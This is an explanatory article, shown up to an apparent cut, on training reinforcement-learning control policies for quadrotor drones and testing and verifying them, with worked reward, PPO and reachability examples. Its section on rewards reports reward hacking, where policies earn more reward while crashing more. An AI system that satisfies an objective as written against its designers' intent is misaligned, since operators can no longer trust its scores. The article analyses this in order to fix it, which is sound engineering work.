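# Testing and Verifying Learned Control Policies for Autonomous Drones

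## How a drone learns to fly from its sensor readings

An autonomous drone is an unmanned aircraft that chooses its own movements during flight. Most small ones are quadrotors, which have four propellers and no wings or rudders. A quadrotor climbs, tilts, turns and travels only by changing the speeds of its four motors. Engineers have traditionally hand-written the rules that set those speeds, but over roughly the past decade researchers have also trained neural networks to do part or all of this job. Such a network is called a *policy*, a function that turns what the drone observes at one moment into its next command. The network learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), almost entirely in simulators, where crashes do not damage a real drone. The racing drones Swift and MonoRace, which have beaten champion human pilots, fly with such policies.

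The rules that a trained policy follows are implicit in thousands or millions of numerical weights, so an engineer cannot find out whether the drone will keep clear of a wall by reading code. The engineer must instead test the policy or prove something about it mathematically. How much either method can show depends on the network's inputs, the commands it outputs, and how much of the flying conventional software still handles.

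### The layers of control

*Controller Diagrams*, in the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, shows the conventional design, a cascade in which each controller sets the target for the next. A program called a state estimator merges noisy readings from gyroscopes, accelerometers, a satellite receiver and perhaps a camera into one estimate of the drone's *state*, which is its position, velocity, attitude (tilt and heading) and rotation rates. A navigation layer sets the next target position. The position controller turns the distance to that target into a desired velocity. The velocity controller turns the difference between desired and estimated velocity into a desired acceleration, which the software converts into a total thrust and a tilt. The attitude controller calculates how fast the drone must rotate to reach that tilt. The rate controller compares this desired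 rotation rate with the gyroscope readings to set the torque, and an allocation step divides the thrust and torque among the four motors.

Lower control layers have to run faster. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), the policy sends the simulated racers new commands 50 times a second, while the rate controller beneath it runs 500 times a second. All the layers belong to one *closed loop*, in which a command moves the drone, the movement changes the next sensor readings, and those readings change the next command. A small error therefore affects later commands, because it puts the drone in a slightly different place, with a different view.

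A network's output can enter this cascade at several levels. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) compared three of them in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*. A policy can command a velocity and a turning rate and leave the rest to conventional controllers. It can command total thrust and three rotation rates, as human racing pilots do, which leaves only the rate controller and the motor allocation beneath it. Or it can set each propeller's thrust directly. The policies that commanded total thrust and rotation rates performed best. They coped better with changes to the aircraft than policies that set each propeller's thrust, and they flew more agile manoeuvres than policies that commanded velocities.

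Later work has not settled on one level of command. *AirGym* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five on the same simulated tasks. Policies that commanded thrust and rotation rates hovered most steadily, but those that commanded velocity hit targets more often and learned to navigate faster. *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Saj, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) replaced the outer control loop of a small Crazyflie drone with a learned policy and kept the drone's attitude and rate controllers. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) controlled the motors directly on ten different real quadrotors, although this approach had looked fragile three years earlier. According to *AcroRL* (2026), higher-level commands suffer less from errors in the simulated aircraft but restrict what the policy can do.

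The level at which the network gives commands also determines what a test result covers. If a drone avoids a tree while a network sends velocity commands, the result applies to the network and the conventional autopilot together. The same network on another autopilot is a different system. Everyday drones still rely mainly on conventional control. PX4 version 1.17 added a flight mode that runs a neural network on the flight controller, but PX4 describes it as a path for research and bench testing, not as a replacement for the production controller. The version 1.18 module documented in PX4's *RAPTOR* is labeled "experimental".

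### Flight as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning needs the flight in the form of a *Markov decision process*. Tayar, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous UAV Flight Navigation in Confined Spaces*, who trained simulated drones to fly through ventilation ducts, give the standard definition as five items, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of situations $s$. Textbooks call $s$ the state, but for a drone among trees it has to include the trees as well as the drone's own motion.
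- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of *actions* $a$, here the commands the policy can give.
- $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that command $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. In training, the simulator's physics supplies it.
- $\mathcal{R}(s, a)$ is the *reward*, a number that scores each step.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor.

"Markov" means memoryless. What happens next depends only on the present situation and action, not on the path that led there, as Luo, Green and colleagues explained in *Reinforcement Learning and Trustworthy Autonomy* (2018), an early tutorial with a simulated camera drone.

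Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and twelve commands a second, a reward about eight seconds away counts for 37% of an immediate one.

A real drone never has access to all of $s$. It receives an *observation* $o$, such as an image, some distances, and an estimate of its own speed. Two different situations can produce the same observation, for instance when one pillar hides another. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Su and Aouf, 2026) reduces this problem by giving each simulated drone a short history of observations. Other designs use a network with internal memory. The policy is then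 a probability distribution over commands, $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights.

### A navigation task in numbers

Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to fly around obstacles to a goal point. At each step it receives

- the remaining distance to the goal along three axes (3 numbers),
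- the roll, pitch and yaw rates (3 numbers),
- the angle between the drone's heading and the direction of the goal (1 number),
- a depth image of 192 by 108 pixels, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour (20,736 numbers).

A separately trained network, the encoder, compresses the image to 128 numbers. Twelve times a second, the policy outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, which the software scales to a forward speed, a vertical speed and a turning rate.

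Their reward has eleven terms. A shorter one shows the mechanism. It combines the clearance term of Dutta and colleagues with a smoothness term from Tayar and colleagues and a progress term from Jin and Shimada (2026), in *DeRep*, another depth-image policy:

$$r_t = w_1 (d_t - d_{t+1}) - w_2 \max\!\left(0,\, 1 - \tfrac{c_{t+1}}{3}\right) - w_3 \lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2 - w_4 k_{t+1}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the goal and $c$ the distance to the nearest obstacle, both in metres, and $k$ is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise. The weights in this example are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 5. Suppose the drone is 20.00 m from its goal. The policy lowers the forward command from 1.0 to 0.9 and raises the turning command from 0 to 0.3. One step later the drone is 19.78 m from the goal and 1.8 m from a pillar.

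| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 × (20.00 − 19.78) | +0.22 |
| Clearance | 0.1 × (1 − 1.8/3) | −0.04 |
| Smoothness | 0.1 × (0.1² + 0.3²) | −0.01 |
| Collision | 5 × 0 | 0 |
| Reward for the step | | +0.17 |

The reward weights determine how the policy trades speed against risk, and they can lead it to accept too much risk. With these numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing lowers the expected return by at most 0.025, with 0.005 from the penalty and up to 0.02 from lost progress. Flying past a pillar at a distance of 1.8 m for a single step lowers it by 0.04. A policy can therefore score nearly perfectly and still crash occasionally, so a high reward at the end of training is weak evidence that a drone is safe.

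### One round of training

The usual algorithm is *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. Each round of training starts with the simulator placing many copies of the drone in different surroundings, where the current policy steers all of them. Because the policy assigns probabilities to actions, the same observation sometimes leads to a slightly sharper turn or a slightly lower speed, and this randomness is how the policy tries new actions. Tayar and colleagues ran 4,096 drones in parallel for 256 steps each, about a million steps per round.

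The program then has to work out which commands helped. A crash may be the fault of a command two seconds earlier. A second network, the *critic*, therefore learns to predict the return from each observation, $V(o)$, and the program compares the prediction with what followed. In its simplest form this comparison, the *advantage*, is

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

If the critic predicted 12.00 before the step in the table and 12.05 after it, the advantage is 0.17 + 0.99 × 12.05 − 12.00, or about 0.10, which means the command turned out a little better than expected. In practice, PPO averages versions of this formula that look further ahead.

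Now the weights change, so that commands with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. No equation for the drone's physics enters this step. Luo and colleagues show why: the probability of a whole flight is a product of the policy's choices and the simulator's transitions, and in the logarithm of that product the transitions form separate terms that do not contain $\theta$. They vanish when one takes the gradient. (Some recent work takes the opposite course. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe*, built a simulator whose equations can be differentiated, and passed the gradient through the physics itself.)

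A large step in the weights could ruin a policy that was flying well, since the million recorded steps describe the old policy and not the new one. PPO limits the damage by clipping. It computes the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of each recorded command and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

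With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making the turn in the example 1.2 times as likely raises the objective from 0.10 to 0.12. Making the turn even more likely doesn't raise the objective further, so the optimizer has no incentive to do so. After a few passes over the data, the program discards the recorded flights and starts the next round with the updated policy. The critic is discarded when training ends, so designers often let it use information no real drone would have, such as the exact mass of the simulated aircraft.

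*Soft actor-critic* (SAC), the main alternative, stores old experience in a large memory and trains on random samples from it, so it needs fewer simulated flights. Its critic predicts the return from a particular command in a particular situation. Its objective adds a bonus for randomness so that the policy keeps exploring.

The evidence is mixed on whether PPO or SAC is more dependable. In the simulated ducts of Tayar and colleagues, PPO learned to pass all seven waypoints without a collision, while SAC never got beyond the third. They started SAC with a learning rate of 0.03, about a hundred times the usual value, which may explain part of its failure. Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 separate policies with SAC, found all of them usable, and report that in their experience PPO is less stable. Neither result is strong evidence about the algorithms in general.

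### Estimated state or images

*Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025) describes one of the simplest possible policies, which converts twelve numbers (position, attitude angles, velocity and rotation rates) into four motor speeds. RAPTOR is nearly as compact, with 2,084 weights, and has flown aircraft weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. Policies of this type hold a position or follow a path. They have no information about obstacles unless another program supplies it, and every error in the state estimate affects their motor commands. Su and Aouf's policy takes 33 numbers, including the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions.

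Policies that take images as input replace more of the conventional navigation system, which builds a map from the camera data, plans a path through it and then follows the path. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) cites shorter delays and less computation, which suit light and cheap aircraft, as reasons to replace these steps with one network. But the input has too many possible values to list, and the image encoder's training affects everything after it. Jin and Shimada measured that effect by training encoders of identical structure in different ways, freezing them, and running the same PPO training on top. When the encoder had only learned to reproduce depth images, the policy crossed a familiar kind of obstacle field without collision in 67% of attempts. This rose to 84% when the encoder had also learned to predict which nearby ground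 the drone could reach, but that policy succeeded in only 53% of attempts on concave obstacles absent from training.

Most of these policies use depth images, because simulators reproduce distances more accurately than colours. *Stereo-Planner* (2026) uses pairs of colour images and needs a large pretrained vision model to extract the geometry that simulated and real scenes share.

Policies described as "image-based" rarely use images alone. Dutta and colleagues, Jin and Shimada, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) all combine depth with an estimate of the drone's state. Jin and Shimada's drone and the racing drone flew indoors under motion capture, which uses a set of fixed cameras to track the aircraft very precisely. Dutta and colleagues' drone flew outdoors using its own estimate, which drifted by up to 3 m. Flights under motion capture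 therefore test obstacle avoidance without the drift in the drone's own estimate, which is one of the larger sources of error in ordinary use.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a drone behaves in the simulator and in real flight. Real motors respond late, battery voltage drops, wind pushes the drone, and depth cameras produce ragged edges where a near object overlaps a distant background. The standard remedy is *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator's physical and visual parameters during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of them. In 2022, Kaufmann and colleagues randomly chose a new mass and inertia within 30% of the measured values for each training flight, and also varied drag and gravity. Dutta and colleagues varied mass and inertia by 10%, disturbed the drone's movement by 5%, blurred the depth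 images and added a delay.

Huang and colleagues flew a real drone along a figure-eight path in an outdoor breeze to measure the benefit of randomizing forces and delays during training. Randomization raised the success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 at 1.6 m/s and from 0.2 to 0.5 at 2.5 m/s, but about half the flights still failed.

Someone also has to choose which parameters to randomize, and it is hard to guess which ones matter. When the same group tested a finished policy in simulation, the drone returned almost exactly to its height despite 25% more inertia, slower motors, weaker torque or delayed gyroscope readings. But a 20% error in the hover throttle, the motor setting that just holds the aircraft up, left it 64 cm too low or 43 cm too high.

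Randomization also has a drawback. Eschmann and colleagues point out that a policy without memory must output commands that would keep the weakest aircraft in the range from crashing, even when it is flying a strong one. To address this, they trained a specialist policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained a single network with memory to imitate them all. That network adapts within milliseconds to the aircraft it is flying.

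A policy can also transfer from simulation to a real drone without domain randomization. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) reports such flights in a forest and among boxes and pedestrians, using a filter that reduces the noisy real depth images to simple geometric shapes like those in the simulator. Transfer also depends on the level of command the policy gives. Dutta and colleagues trained on a simulated drone of 0.75 kg and flew one of more than 7 kg, far outside their 10% range. Their policy gives velocity commands, so the commercial autopilot that carries them out compensates for most of the extra weight.

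### Scenarios, requirements and two ways of checking them

All 24 of those outdoor flights counted as successes because the drone stopped within 1 m of the goal according to its own positioning device. In the 18 flights that relied on the onboard camera and inertial sensors, the drone stopped an average of 2.27 m from the goal, as measured by tape. Both figures are correct, but the first depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. A claim about a drone's performance is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies both the flight conditions and the criterion for success.

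A *scenario* is a full description of one test flight: mission, obstacles, weather, sensor conditions and starting state. An example is a flight to a point 25 m ahead at no more than 3 m/s, with pillars in a triangle, a crosswind of 14 km/h, low sun on the camera, and the drone hovering at the start. A *safety requirement* is a precise condition that the flight must meet, such as staying at least 1.5 m from every obstacle. If $c_\sigma(t)$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time $t$ in scenario $\sigma$, the safety margin of a flight lasting $T$ seconds is

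$$m(\sigma) = \min_{0 \le t \le T} c_\sigma(t) - 1.5$$

and the flight meets the requirement if $m(\sigma) \ge 0$. Unlike the reward, this margin permits no trade: a fast and smooth flight that passes 1.4 m from a wall fails.

*Testing* means running particular scenarios $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$, in a simulator or in the air, and checking the margin $m(\sigma_i)$ of each. Neural network researchers usually use *verification* to mean proving that $m(\sigma) \ge 0$ for every scenario in a stated set, including infinitely many that are never run. (Aviation standards use the word more broadly, to include testing.) A proof applies to a mathematical model of the drone and to the stated set of scenarios. A test can use the real aircraft in real wind, but it establishes only what happened in the chosen scenarios.

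Dutta and colleagues also tested their policy in 1,000 simulated flights at each of several top speeds. A program generated the obstacle courses at random from pillars, panels and walls, the same three types of obstacle used in the training courses. At a top speed of 3 m/s, the policy reached the goal 989 times. Raising the top speed to 6 m/s, which meant changing one line of the scenario, reduced that to 878.

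## Why tests of some situations say little about others

Passing a test in one situation is evidence about an untested situation only if there is reason to expect the drone to behave similarly in both, and with learned policies there often isn't.

### Policies fit the situations in their training

Training adjusts a network's weights using only the observations that occur in the simulated flights. The network also outputs commands for other observations, but the consequences of those commands were never evaluated during training. The commands may still be good if the new situation resembles one from training in the relevant ways.

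Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, measured how much the training layouts affect success. They trained four depth-camera policies in a simulated room with five upright panels, varying only the panels' placement. Each policy then made 200 flights in each kind of room, and 200 more among ten randomly placed panels, a layout none of them had trained on. The table gives some of the success rates.

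| Panels during training | The one fixed layout | Five panels at random | Ten panels at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 99.5% | 75.0% | 54.5% |
| Five fixed layouts | 88.0% | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| New positions each flight, spread evenly | 97.0% | 89.5% | 72.0% |
| New positions each flight, fully random | 91.5% | 88.0% | 67.0% |

A tester who used only the fixed layout would have ranked the first policy best, yet it crashed in 44.5% of its flights among ten panels. Training on five layouts was enough for five panels in new places but hardly helped with ten. The figures come from one trained policy per row, so the gap between 72% and 67% means little. The group also flew the policies on a real drone in an L-shaped corridor with industrial obstacles, where the fixed-layout policy failed all three attempts and the other three policies succeeded in all of theirs.

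Tests that resemble training can also hide a difference between two policies. *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) compared two versions of a policy, one trained with a reward penalty for flying fast near obstacles and one without it. In new scenes of the kind used early in training, both reached the goal about 99% of the time. In four denser or differently arranged test scenarios, the version trained with the penalty succeeded in 97.2% of flights, compared with 90.6% for the other.

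The same problem arises when the aircraft changes. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained policies for two racing drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers. They trained some of the policies on simulated aircraft whose parameters varied by up to 30% from those of one drone. On the other drone, these policies crashed in at least 99.8% of 1,000 simulated flights, because the two ranges of parameters did not overlap.

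Delay is easy to overlook because a simulator can deliver sensor readings and commands instantly. *FlightBench* (2024), a comparison of navigation methods, includes a simulation in which communication between programs adds about 45 milliseconds. In its tests, a policy with complete information about the obstacles succeeded in nine of ten flights when trained with random delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds, and in three of ten when trained without them. A camera-based policy succeeded in five of ten flights with that training and in none without it.

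### Small errors can grow or die out

One slightly wrong command rarely crashes a drone. Its effect depends on what the closed loop does with the resulting error. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the drone's position at step $t$ and the position it would have had without some small disturbance. If each step multiplies this distance by a factor $g$, then

$$e_t = g^t e_0$$

At 50 steps a second, there are 150 steps in three seconds. If a 1 mm error grows by 5% per step, it reaches about 1.5 m in that time, since $1.05^{150} \approx 1{,}500$. If it shrinks by 5% per step, it falls to about 0.0005 mm, since $0.95^{150} \approx 0.0005$.

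The factor $g$ depends on both the aircraft and the policy. In the simplest case, a drone has drifted off its path and each command removes a fraction $k$ of the error, so $g = 1 - k$. With $k = 0.05$, the error shrinks. If an unfamiliar observation makes the policy steer slightly the wrong way, $k$ is negative and the error grows. It also grows if $k$ is greater than 2, because each correction then overshoots by more than the original error. With delay, much gentler corrections can also overshoot, because each command responds to an error from several steps earlier.

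Errors tend to shrink while a drone hovers or follows a path, provided that the policy steers in the right direction and the motors have spare thrust. They tend to grow where the policy must choose between options. If a pillar is straight ahead, a difference of a few millimetres in the drone's position can determine whether it passes on the left or the right. Both routes may be safe, but testing one doesn't show that the other is.

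A real drone's state has many components, so a single factor is a simplification. The general measure is the *maximal Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda$, the average logarithmic growth per step of a very small difference between two states. If the two states start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart, then after $t$ steps, for as long as the distance remains small, it is roughly

$$\delta_t \approx e^{\lambda t}\,\delta_0$$

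Growth of 5% per step corresponds to $\lambda \approx 0.049$. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) estimated this exponent for trained policies in seven simulated tasks, none of them with drones. Policies trained with SAC or a related algorithm had negative exponents in simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, so small differences shrank. In walking and running tasks the exponents were positive. Changing a walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different walk after 50 steps. By analogy, hovering is more like balancing a pole, and fast flight through clutter may be more like running, but the paper tested neither.

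In imitation learning, a network copies an expert's recorded commands. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that on some systems that the expert keeps stable but that may be unstable without control, errors grow exponentially whatever the form of the learned policy. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a lower-level controller that drives a robot to each commanded position removes this instability, although a bad policy can still make the combined system unstable. If the same reasoning holds for reinforcement learning, a policy that sends velocity commands to a conventional autopilot has an advantage over one that sets motor thrusts and must keep the aircraft stable itself.

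Stable lower layers don't help if their input stays wrong, because they steer accurately to the wrong place. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) simulated falsified satellite positions with errors small enough to pass the state estimator's consistency checks. The success rate of a policy that sends velocity commands fell from about 98% to 28–29%. An optimizer chose these errors to do damage, so ordinary satellite noise should be much less harmful.

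### The cause may be missing from the observation

A policy without memory responds identically to identical observations. If two scenes differ only by a hanging cable that the camera does not register, the policy flies the same way in both. A successful flight without the cable is therefore no evidence that the drone would miss the cable when it is there. *UCorr* (2025), which presents a wire-detection network for drones, reports that wires are often one pixel wide or less in a camera image. For example, in an image 192 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, each pixel near the centre spans about 5 cm at a distance of 5 m, so a 1 cm cable fills about a fifth of a pixel.

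Large obstacles can go unobserved as well, if they are outside the camera's view. Camci and Kayacan (2019), in *End-to-End Motion Planning of Quadrotors Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that their early depth-camera policy crashed in the simulated slalom courses only while moving sideways or vertically, with the obstacle out of sight. Azad and colleagues attribute most collisions of more recent policies in tight clutter to the same cause. During training, their simulator penalized the drone for being close to obstacles in any direction, but the policy received input from only the 89 degrees in front of it.

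Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *WAND* that the same observation can require different commands in different winds, because a camera cannot detect wind. They trained a network to estimate the wind's push from the drone's last ten readings of thrust, attitude, acceleration and velocity. When the policy received this estimate, the success rate across 12 simulated wind settings was on average 8.3 percentage points higher than when the estimate was used only to correct the acceleration commands. The drone also took different paths past the same obstacles in opposite crosswinds when the policy had the estimate.

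*Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for hovering. Policies were trained in five simulated wind conditions, from still air to a detailed simulation of atmospheric turbulence, and each was tested in all five. Scores hardly depended on which wind condition was used for training or testing. The motors' remaining thrust and torque limited performance, rather than the realism of the training wind. The two findings are compatible because a drone hovering in open air can let a gust push it a little and then correct its position, whereas a drone beside a wall may not have the room.

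Simulated tests, however many are run, cannot reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. The drone in *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields* (2025) succeeded in 90% of simulated flights and 80% of real ones. Most of the real failures were collisions with foliage that swayed in the air from the drone's propellers, an effect the simulator did not include.

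### The reward only approximates safety

A short calculation gives the risk that a reward makes worthwhile. Suppose a risky shortcut earns an extra reward $b$ and adds a probability $p$ of a crash, which costs $L$ in total, including the rewards the drone would have collected later. The shortcut raises the expected return if

$$b - pL > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \frac{b}{L}$$

If the reward function subtracts 10 for a crash and adds 0.5 for a shortcut, taking the shortcut increases the expected reward whenever it adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of crashing. A policy that takes the shortcut and crashes once in 21 flights as a result has optimized its reward correctly, though few operators would accept that crash rate.

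A higher crash penalty can interfere with learning. The racing reward in *SkyDreamer* (2025) has no penalty for hitting a gate, because such penalties slowed learning and brought no benefit. Instead, a collision ends the flight and forfeits the remaining reward. Zanatta and colleagues also set their crash penalty to zero.

Ferede and colleagues found that a policy can collect more reward and still crash more often. Their reward counts metres of progress and subtracts 10 for a collision. For the 5-inch drone, the policy trained with 30% variation in the aircraft's parameters averaged a reward of 74 per flight and crashed once in 1,000 simulated flights, while the policy trained without variation averaged 99 and crashed 20 times. Tayar and colleagues recorded a more extreme case in their simulated ducts. The average reward of their SAC policy rose from about 2,000 to 5,400 during training because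 the drone flew further into the duct before hitting the wall, but it still crashed in every flight.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not as intended. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from gaps in the simulated environment. SkyDreamer's designers had to close a gap in their simulator, which does not model contact with the podium the real drone starts on. They added a collision rule that makes the drone climb before it accelerates towards the gate.

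Learned policies are hard to test because the risk they accept depends on their training scenarios. A policy trained in still air may cut corners closely because doing so almost never caused a crash. It has no separate clearance rule that would still apply in a crosswind.

### There are too many scenarios to run

Testers can't solve this problem by testing every situation, because there are too many. Suppose ten parameters describe a scenario, including wind speed, payload, delay and obstacle spacing, and a tester tries five values of each. That makes $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ combinations, which would take more than 18 years to simulate in sequence at one minute per flight.

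With 4,096 simulated drones running in parallel, the number Tayar and colleagues used for training, the same tests of ten parameters take less than two days. But the positions of ten pillars alone require twenty coordinates, and testing every combination of five values for each would take those 4,096 simulators about 44,000 years.

A grid also leaves the values between its points untested. Azad and colleagues varied only the speed of obstacles crossing the drone's path and kept the layout and directions fixed. The policy with the extra speed penalty succeeded in 23 of 24 flights at an obstacle speed of 1 m/s, in 13 at 2 m/s and in 17 at 4 m/s. Some of this variation may be chance, but the drop from 1 to 2 m/s is large, and a tester who tried only 1 m/s would have missed it.

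Conventional flight software must handle just as many situations as a learned policy, but engineers can trace a requirement to particular lines of code and see which situations the code treats the same way. If the drone must return home when its battery falls below 20%, a reviewer can find the comparison that triggers the return and see that wind speed doesn't affect it. Tests just above and just below 20% can then represent a vast number of other situations.

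A trained network has no such grouping. The small racing network of Ferede and colleagues has 192 hidden neurons, each either inactive or passing on a signal. Every pattern of active neurons gives a different linear formula for the motor commands, and there are up to $2^{192}$ patterns. No pattern corresponds to a requirement such as keeping 1.5 m from a wall.

### Conventional autopilots also fail, and varied training helps

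Tracing requirements to code shows that a program does what its designers specified, but not that they foresaw every situation. The drone in *Rapid Quadrotor Navigation in Diverse Environments using an Onboard Depth Camera* (2024) flew with a hand-written planner and hit thin branches in a forest three times because the depth sensor had missed them. In a cave, particles stirred up by the rotors interfered with its downward-facing camera, and the drone flew into the ground. In the hardest maze of *FlightBench*, three conventional planners succeeded in 20% to 60% of flights and three learned methods in 30% to 50%.

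Results in strong wind differ on whether learned policies or conventional controllers are safer. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) took a policy trained in simulated winds of 3 to 12 m/s and tested it at 13 to 15 m/s. The policy's average position error was 1.30 m, compared with 5.19 m for a simple conventional controller, which sometimes lost the aircraft completely. In Huang's simulations, however, a well-tuned conventional controller never crashed.

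Domain randomization widens the range of situations a policy can handle, most dependably within the range the designers varied. Ferede and colleagues also trained one policy on a range of aircraft wide enough to include both of their racing drones. It crashed in 5.4% of simulated flights with the 3-inch drone and 1.2% with the 5-inch drone, whereas policies specialized for one drone had almost always crashed when flying the other. The broader training made the policy somewhat slower.

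Results beyond those limits vary widely. Eschmann and colleagues trained their policy with memory only on simulated aircraft with four identical propellers, but it still followed its path on a quadrotor with four different ones. It also flew in gusts of up to 10 m/s. In *Crazyflow* (2026), a path-following policy trained on a single simulated drone remained stable on several modified real ones, including one with added weight. But Ferede and colleagues' policies without randomization, which passed 46 gates in simulation, passed only five to seven in real flights with the 3-inch drone. Racing close to the limits of the motors probably leaves less room for error than following a set path.

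New kinds of obstacle movement seem harder to handle than a new aircraft weight. The policy in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained only among stationary obstacles and succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving ones. Azad and colleagues tested two policies against crossing obstacles. Neither had trained with moving obstacles, and at 5 m/s they succeeded in only 33% and 38% of flights. The depth-camera policy in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* trained among simple shapes and reached its goal in 86% of flights through photorealistic simulated scenes, but it had trouble in mazes that required turning back.

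Robustness to one kind of change does not imply robustness to another. Dutta and colleagues compared their policy with an earlier one, MAVRL, in 35 combinations of aircraft scale and obstacle density. MAVRL, which had trained in denser clutter, did as well or better at the original scale, particularly among closely spaced obstacles. As the simulated drone grew heavier and more powerful, MAVRL's success rate fell quickly while the other policy's held. Overall, MAVRL did worse in 26 of the 35 combinations.

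An unseen environment may be harder or easier than the ones a policy trained on. Camci and Kayacan's policy reached the goal in 87% of its runs through three unseen environments, more often than in the slalom courses it had trained on, because the new environments were easier.

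## Mathematical proofs for policies that are given the drone's state

The usual way to prove a property of every flight that can start within a range of states is to calculate with the whole range at once. This method suits policies that receive the drone's state as numbers, because the equations of motion then determine the policy's next input. A proof for a policy that receives camera images would also need equations that turn each state into an image.

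### Following a range of states

*Reachability analysis* computes the reachable set, which contains all the states the drone can be in at a given time, starting from a given set of states. With a policy that gives ten commands a second, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Choose a set of starting states, for example all positions and velocities within 0.4 of zero.
2. Bound every command that the network can output for a state in this set.
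3. Push the set through the equations of motion, allowing any command within those bounds. The result contains every state the drone can be in a tenth of a second later.
4. Check this set, and the states in between, against the safety requirement.
5. Return to step 2 with the new set, until the flight time is over.

The exact reachable set usually has too complicated a shape to compute, so the software computes an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that certainly contains the exact one but usually has some excess. If the over-approximation stays at least 1.5 m from every wall, so does every flight in the model. If it comes closer, the proof fails and the result is "unknown". This is not evidence that the drone would crash, because the part near the wall may belong to the excess.

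### How the excess grows

Suppose a drone is $x$ metres from its target and each command removes a tenth of that distance:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,x_t$$

If $x$ starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the true range after one step is 0.81 to 0.99. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound this range, bounds the two terms separately. The first lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.09 and 0.11, so the difference lies between 0.9 − 0.11 = 0.79 and 1.1 − 0.09 = 1.01. Neither extreme can occur, because each requires two different values of $x$ at once. For example, a result of 0.79 would require the drone to be 0.9 m from the target in the first term and 1.1 m in the second.

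At each step, the true width shrinks by 10% but the computed width grows by 10%, and the next step starts from that overestimate.

| Steps | True range (m) | Computed range (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0.79 to 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.31 to 0.38 | 0.09 to 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.065 to 0.079 | −1.01 to 1.16 |
| 50 | 0.0046 to 0.0057 | −11.7 to 11.7 |

After 50 steps, the true range is 1 mm wide, but the computed range is more than 23 m wide. If there were a wall 2 m behind the target, the proof would fail even though this drone never overshoots.

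The remedy here is to write the equation as $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t$, so that $x$ appears only once. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example in which rearranging an expression determines whether a proof succeeds. The proof needs the expression never to exceed zero. It fails when the expression is multiplied out, because the computed bounds are −5.75 and 1.5, but succeeds when the expression is factored, because the bounds are then −5 and 0. Nobody can simplify a network with thousands of weights by hand, so the software needs a general way to keep track of the command's dependence on the state.

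### Keeping track of the dependence

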